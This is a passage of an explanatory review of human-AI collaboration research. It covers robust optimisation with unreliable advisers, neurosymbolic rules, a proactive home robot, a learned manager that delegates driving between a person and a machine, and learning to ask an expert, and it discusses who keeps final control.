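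The guarantee weakens quickly as the search goes on. With six inputs and ten experiments, d^(T+1) is about 363 million, while the researchers scaled their test functions from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds, but they expect the real loss to be much smaller because the method rejects some proposals. The proof also assumes that the statistical model describes the sources correctly, which is hard to know when the source is a person. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem of how the method performs in longer searches.

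They repeated each main experiment 100 times and added their safeguard to three existing methods. In one test, the cheap source ranked the settings in exactly the reverse order. The methods with the safeguard found the best setting on a smaller budget than the originals, although for one of the three the difference was slight. In another test, the methods could query three cheap sources of varying quality. The originals made about 40 percent of their queries to sources that were irrelevant or not worth the price, and the safeguard reduced regret for all three methods. On a second problem of this kind, it clearly helped only one method.

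The most realistic test was to tune five settings of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees, to predict the progression of diabetes from 442 examples. The slow source trained 100 trees and the fast one trained 10, using a tenth of the computation. One robust method almost kept up with its original version, but another fell behind in the second half of the budget because its caution slowed the search even though the fast source was very reliable.

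None of these experiments involved people. The auxiliary sources, which take less effort to query, were mathematical functions and, in the last test, a smaller version of the same program. Mikkola and colleagues hoped that their method would make it safer to involve experts, who may know one part of the problem precisely and be no help elsewhere. This would still be a lot of work for an expert, because each search on the six-input problems started with 24 evaluations from every auxiliary source. A person in that role would have to put a number on 24 candidate settings before the search began.

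### Efficiency and robustness

The digit experiments support the claim about efficiency, but only for labels. With the same labels, the best combination of rules and operators cut the error rate from 4.8 to 2.0 percent. However, training with rules took 1 hour and 52 minutes instead of about 35 minutes, and someone had to find operators that worked. Van Krieken and colleagues also report that Ladder Networks, an earlier method without such rules, reached 98.9 percent accuracy with 100 labelled images.

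The experiments did not test whether the rules made the network more robust, for example to damaged images or unfamiliar handwriting. The results show, however, that learning from rules is fragile, because a poor choice of operator can make the network perform worse than it would without the rules.

In Mikkola and colleagues' work, advice can save or waste money depending on its quality. Their method protects learning from bad advice, whereas the 2019 plan expected human knowledge to make learning robust. Neither paper includes a test in which a person adds or corrects knowledge while the system learns. The digit rules were fixed before training, and the simulated advisers answered only the queries that the method selected.

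### Is it still worth writing knowledge down?

A broader objection is that researchers would do better to spend their effort on data and computing power than on rules. Large models trained mainly on data have learned to translate, write software and answer questions in most fields without rules for these tasks. Rules also take experts' time to write, have exceptions and cover only a small part of what a system needs to know. Crowley and Lukowicz conceded part of this in the 2019 plan's section on perception, where they called the background knowledge people use to interpret situations "far too complex to be hand-coded" and wanted systems to acquire it automatically.

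Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. One argument its researchers make for explicit knowledge is that it lets people check and control a system. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, cite safety guarantees as one advantage that applications have already demonstrated. They also criticise their own field for producing an "alphabet soup" of systems built to do well on the latest benchmarks, with no agreed definition of what these have in common.

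In their proposed definition, a logic function measures how far each possible situation satisfies a rule, and a belief function gives the weight the system assigns to that situation. The system multiplies the two values for each situation and adds up the results. The cat picture has four possible situations, and only "a cat but not an animal" breaks the rule. If the two scores are independent probabilities, that situation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the rule holds with probability 0.37, the same figure as Reichenbach's.

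Fuzzy truth and probability do not always agree. In De Smet and De Raedt's example, happiness requires a coffee or a publication. In Łukasiewicz logic, half a coffee and half a publication satisfy it completely, whereas two independent 50 percent chances leave a 25 percent chance of having neither. De Smet and De Raedt list 26 existing systems that fit their definition. A common definition makes the systems easier to compare, but the objection remains that a large model might do as well without the logic.

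*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) addresses the effort of writing rules more directly. In its framework, people and AI components interact through a shared store of symbolic knowledge, made up of rules, knowledge graphs and formal vocabularies. The first version can come from a person or from data. People can revise it at any time, and a program adds knowledge that it extracts from past interactions. Experts therefore do not have to write everything themselves and can concentrate on correcting errors and filling gaps.

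Scaraggi and colleagues expect this to help most where data is scarce or changes quickly. A medical rule could cover a patient group that rarely appears in the training data, and security analysts could add a new kind of attack to the store with less need to retrain the whole system. Rules could also block a robot's dangerous actions or determine when it should hand a decision to a person.

The framework is conceptual, and Scaraggi and colleagues acknowledge that few collaborative systems use neurosymbolic methods so far. One study they review used a language model to break cooking and cleaning tasks into steps a machine could carry out. A knowledge graph corrected the names of objects and actions, and a person helped fix the remaining errors. This combination completed more tasks than the language model alone and processed less text. Explicit knowledge was useful here as an addition to a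 large model, which is consistent with the objection.

How much control a shared rule gives people depends on whether it applies during training or while the system is running. In van Krieken's method, a rule affects the network only during training. Anyone who edits the rule has to train the network again, and the network may still break the new rule if the labelled examples conflict with it. A rule that checks a system's actions while it is running takes effect immediately, but it relies on the network to recognise the things the rule refers to, so a rule against vacuuming up animals will not protect a cat that the robot has mistaken for a cushion.

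## Planning and sharing decisions with a person

The systems described so far take knowledge from people. Partners in the network also studied when a system working alongside someone should offer help, and whether it or the person should make the next decision. The network did not report its results by theme, so it is unclear which theme it assigned this work to. Neither ISIR nor AI4Europe's *Proactive communication in social robots* names a theme for the microproject on helpful robots. Both lines of work fit human-in-the-loop planning about as well as they fit the network's theme on collaboration between people and AI.

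### A robot that offers help without being asked

Most robots wait for a request. Sorbonne University, Örebro University and SoftBank Robotics Europe wanted one that volunteers useful information, and ISIR lists four steps for it. Suppose a woman is packing for a hike. The robot should:

- estimate her goal, from what she is packing;
- infer what she and the robot each know about the likely outcomes (the robot has a forecast of hail, which she may not have seen);
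- detect an opportunity to help, such as a warning while she is still indoors;
- choose an action from the opportunities it has found.

*Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022), which had funding from HumanE-AI-Net, compares two methods of finding such opportunities. In one, the robot reasons about the person's intentions. It has a list of possible goals, and a planning program works out the shortest way to reach each from the current situation. The robot assumes the person is pursuing the goal with the fewest steps left, then takes the next step for her or tells her what it is.

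In the scenario, the person might go hiking, walk the dog, watch television or read. Each goal takes four steps, so at breakfast the robot cannot tell which one she has in mind and does nothing. Once she picks up the backpack, hiking needs three more steps and the others still need four. If she had picked up the water bottle first, hiking and television would have tied, because both require it. The rule also favours short goals. If the list included a one-step goal, the robot would assume she was pursuing it before she had done anything.

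The other method reasons about possible futures. Every situation has a desirability between 0 and 1, and the robot looks up to two steps ahead to see what will happen if it does nothing. The value of an action is then

value = min(undesirability without the action, desirability after it)

where undesirability is 1 minus desirability. Dirty dishes after breakfast lower desirability to 0.6, so cleaning them is worth at most 0.4. Being outdoors has a desirability of 0 in hail and 0.4 in rain. A warning is therefore worth 1.0 if the robot considers the worse outcome and 0.6 if it considers the better one. These values are possible only if the model treats the future after a warning as fully desirable, as though people always listened. In the scenario the person ignores the warning, and the robot repeats it.

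To combine the methods, Buyukgoz and colleagues gave actions based on intentions a value on the same scale, which came to 0.5 in this scenario. The robot then chose the action with the highest value:

| What the person has done | Intentions only | Futures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started breakfast | Nothing | Plan to clean the dishes | Plan to clean the dishes |
| Picked up the backpack | Fetch the water bottle | Clean the dishes | Fetch the water bottle |
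| Picked up the compass too | Say she is ready to leave | Warn about hail | Warn about hail |

The robot that considered only intentions would have helped the hiker set out in the hail. In good weather, the robot that considered only futures would have cleaned the dishes instead of helping with the hike. The combined robot avoids both failures, but its choices depend on numbers the researchers supplied. If dirty dishes had lowered desirability to 0.4 instead of 0.6, cleaning them could have been worth 0.6, and the robot would have left the water bottle where it was.

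The scenario ran as text on a console, without a robot or a real person, and the researchers supplied the goals and possible futures. They planned to connect the system to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and study it with users in a home.

The system also doesn't reason about what people know. Buyukgoz and colleagues write that it represents only the physical world, and they leave people's knowledge and beliefs to future work. Their robot would therefore warn someone about hail even if she had just read the forecast aloud. AI4Europe nevertheless lists "2nd order perspective awareness", or reasoning about what another person knows, among the microproject's main achievements.

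Unnecessary warnings matter because people may stop listening to them. In *When May I Help You?*, pairs of people solve an escape room with a humanoid robot. The paper describes a trade-off between speaking up unasked, which may help in time but may also interrupt, and waiting to be asked, which preserves human control but may miss chances to help. Buyukgoz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a robotic shopping assistant, in which users preferred a medium level of initiative to a high or low one.

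### A manager that chooses who acts

In a car that either a person or a computer can drive, the wrong choice of driver can cause a crash. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022), from Italy's National Research Council (CNR), surveys mathematical models and algorithms that a machine could use to understand the people it works with. Some models learn from behaviour. Imitation learning copies what a driver does, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain it, such as a preference for a smooth ride over a fast one. Other models represent a person's beliefs and biases directly, such as a driver's mistaken belief that the next lane is empty. Fuchs and colleagues wrote that shared control needs clear guidance on who should be in charge and when, which requires knowing where the system is likely to make errors and how people perceive them.

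CORDIS lists a 2023 survey article by the same three researchers and a 2023 article on delegation between drivers who cannot see well. In their later papers on delegation, the researchers acknowledge other funders, so those papers are a partner's research rather than a documented result of the network.

These papers develop a "manager", a program that learns through reinforcement learning whether the person or the machine should act. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) had the manager choose which team member acted at each step on a grid. Some members could move further in one turn than others. A member that always moves three cells in a straight line is fast in the open but hits walls in narrow passages, so the manager had to learn where each member was useful. It significantly outperformed the other ways of managing the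 team.

A human driver could hardly work with a manager that might take the wheel away at every moment. In the version that Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, tested on driving, the manager steps in only when the car breaks a preset limit:

- **States.** The manager observes the start, the end and each moment when the car goes too fast, gets too close to another vehicle or collides. It sees nothing in between.
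- **Actions.** It gives control to one of the drivers, who may be the one already driving.
- **Reward.** At the end of each run it receives R = G − tanh(δ Σ ρₓcₓ).

G is 1 if the car reached its goal and 0 otherwise. For each type of violation x, ρₓ is how often it occurred and cₓ is its weight, which was 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision. Tanh keeps the penalty between 0 and 1, and δ sets how quickly it grows. The published value of δ, 300, is puzzling because if ρ for speeding is only 0.002, the penalty is already 0.995, which leaves almost no room to punish a collision more severely.

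The manager learns from results which driver does well in which situation, and it treats the person and the machine in the same way. It does not need the detailed models of people that the survey describes.

### Results at a simulated junction

Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager at a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights. The car had to turn left, turn right or go straight on, while two other vehicles made no effort to avoid it unless they were following it. Both drivers were programs that controlled only the car's speed. The researchers made them miss other vehicles for different reasons. The "human" might be distracted or see poorly at night, and the machine might overlook cars of a certain colour.

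When one driver made no such errors, the manager learned to rely on it. In the harder tests, both drivers had weaknesses. When the human saw poorly in the dark and the machine missed certain colours, the manager's success rate over 250 test runs was more than 54 percent higher than the better driver's for right turns and more than 175 percent higher for left turns. It was over 110 percent and 187 percent higher, respectively, than the rate of a manager that chose at random. In the abstract, the 187 percent is a comparison with the best single driver, but in the results section it is a comparison with the random manager.

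These percentages are relative, and they are large partly because the drivers were so bad. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the better driver must have completed fewer than 37 percent of left turns alone. The manager still outperformed both drivers by using each where the other was likely to miss a vehicle.

The junction does not show how much better a perfect manager would have done. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, compared the manager with the optimal solution on small grids. Some cells ended the run in failure, and the researchers trained team members to tolerate different amounts of danger. For example, a cautious member might lose 20 points for standing next to such a cell and 10 points for being two cells away. The manager had its own minimum distance from these cells and stepped in when the team came closer. It learned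 to produce paths that were optimal or nearly optimal in both length and the number of times it had to delegate.

None of these experiments involved real people; Fuchs and colleagues left that to future work. Their model has no term for the seconds a driver needs to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. The manager intervenes only after the car has broken a limit, so a person who takes over when the car is already too close to another may have no time to brake.

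### The cost of asking

A machine can also keep control and ask a person about difficult cases. Suppose a wrong decision costs 10, the person is right 90 percent of the time, and asking costs 1.5 in time and interruption. If the machine asks and follows the answer, the average cost is

1.5 + 0.10 × 10 = 2.5

If the system acts alone and is right with probability p, the average loss is 10 × (1 − p). Acting alone gives a lower average loss only when p is above 75 percent.

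Setting the threshold correctly requires knowing how reliable the person is. If the person is actually right 80 percent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 3.5 and the threshold drops to 65 percent. A machine that is right 70 percent of the time would then ask when it should act, with an expected loss of 3.5 instead of 3. If the person is right 98 percent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1.7 and the threshold rises to 83 percent. A machine that is right 80 percent of the time would then act alone when it should ask. Each percentage point of error in estimating the person's reliability moves the threshold by one point.

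An accurate average can mislead too. If a driver is right 95 percent of the time by day and 70 percent at night, and a fifth of decisions fall at night, the average is 90 percent. The correct threshold is 80 percent by day and 55 percent at night. A machine that based a single threshold of 75 percent on the average would ask too rarely by day and too often at night, when the driver is less reliable.

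### Using the answer instead of obeying it

In this example the person's answer replaces the machine's, an arrangement that researchers call learning to defer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) showed that this arrangement can fail to use everything the two know together. In the paper's example, a patient has one of four conditions, and identifying it takes two yes-or-no facts. The machine knows one from the vital signs, and the doctor knows the other from the patient's history. Each can only narrow the four conditions down to two, so a system that picks one of their answers is right half the time, whereas a system that combined the two facts would always be right.

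Their alternative, learning to ask, uses one model that works alone and another that also takes the expert's input. A selector decides when to consult the expert, within a budget. The best rule is to estimate how much the input would reduce the expected error in each case, then ask about the cases with the largest reductions until the budget runs out. With a budget of 10 percent, the system consults the expert on at most 10 percent of cases, the ones where the input should help most.

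Pugnana and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. The system had to decide whether the patient was healthy. They simulated an expert from the physicians' recorded judgements and found that the form of the answer mattered:

- When the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer.
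- When the expert's input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy was up to about 5 percent higher than with deferral. This largest gain came when the system asked about 90 percent of the images.

With the more detailed input, the system beat both the expert and the machine working alone only when it consulted the expert on at least 95 percent of images, which would save a hospital little work. The comparison also favours the new method because the shares contain several physicians' opinions while the verdict imitates a single physician's, so some of the gain may come from having more opinions.

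When the researchers trained the model with expert input first, the system relied on that input too much and the model that worked alone performed worse. Penalizing requests for expert input during training raised accuracy by up to 16 percent when the system could ask about only a tenth of the images. Training all the parts together largely avoided the problem.

### Who has the final say?

Natarajan and colleagues distinguish human-in-the-loop from AI-in-the-loop systems by who makes the decisions. A video recommender that users can correct is human-in-the-loop, because the AI still decides what to show. A program that reminds a doctor about a patient's diabetes when the doctor is about to prescribe steroids is AI-in-the-loop, because the doctor decides and would be treating the patient even without the program. Natarajan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a reasonable measure for human-in-the-loop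 systems, but that AI-in-the-loop systems need tests of how they affect people and their goals.

By this distinction, the proactive robot is mostly AI-in-the-loop, because the hiker can ignore its warning and go out. It should be tested on whether people make better decisions and still want the robot around after a month, neither of which a console run can measure. The robot does have some power of its own, since it decides when to speak and fetches things without asking, using a scale of desirability that the hiker did not choose.

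In the CNR manager, by contrast, the AI decides who drives, even when a person is driving, and its model gives the person no way to refuse or take back control. Natarajan and colleagues put driving in dense city traffic among the tasks where the person should be in control and the AI should assist. Learning to ask also keeps authority with the machine. In Pugnana and colleagues' system, the model uses the doctor's answer as one more input to its final verdict, whereas under deferral the doctor decides the cases the machine hands over.

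This conflicts with the agenda's promise that people keep final control, and with the network's aim, as ISIR describes it, of respecting "human autonomy and self-determination". Natarajan and colleagues themselves offer the best reply, which is that the two kinds of system are usually nested, with automation handling well-defined parts of a task that a person directs. A driver could set the manager's speed and distance limits, decide which roads it may operate on and switch it off. The manager would then choose between drivers only within those bounds. The CNR design suits this arrangement because the limits are separate from what the manager learns, although the researchers set them in the experiments.

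The reply works well for the X-ray system. A doctor can read the model's prediction, compare it with the images and overrule it, though this takes some time. Researchers would then have to measure the accuracy of the doctor's final decisions, which may be higher or lower than the model's.

The promise of final control is harder to apply in a car. In one of the CNR tests, the distracted driver noticed no other vehicles, and the manager was useful because it kept that driver from the wheel. If the driver can take back control at any moment, this protection disappears when it is most needed. Otherwise, the driver has final control only before the journey, when agreeing to the limits. Such an agreement may be reasonable, like handing over car keys before drinking, but it gives the driver less control than was promised in the agenda.
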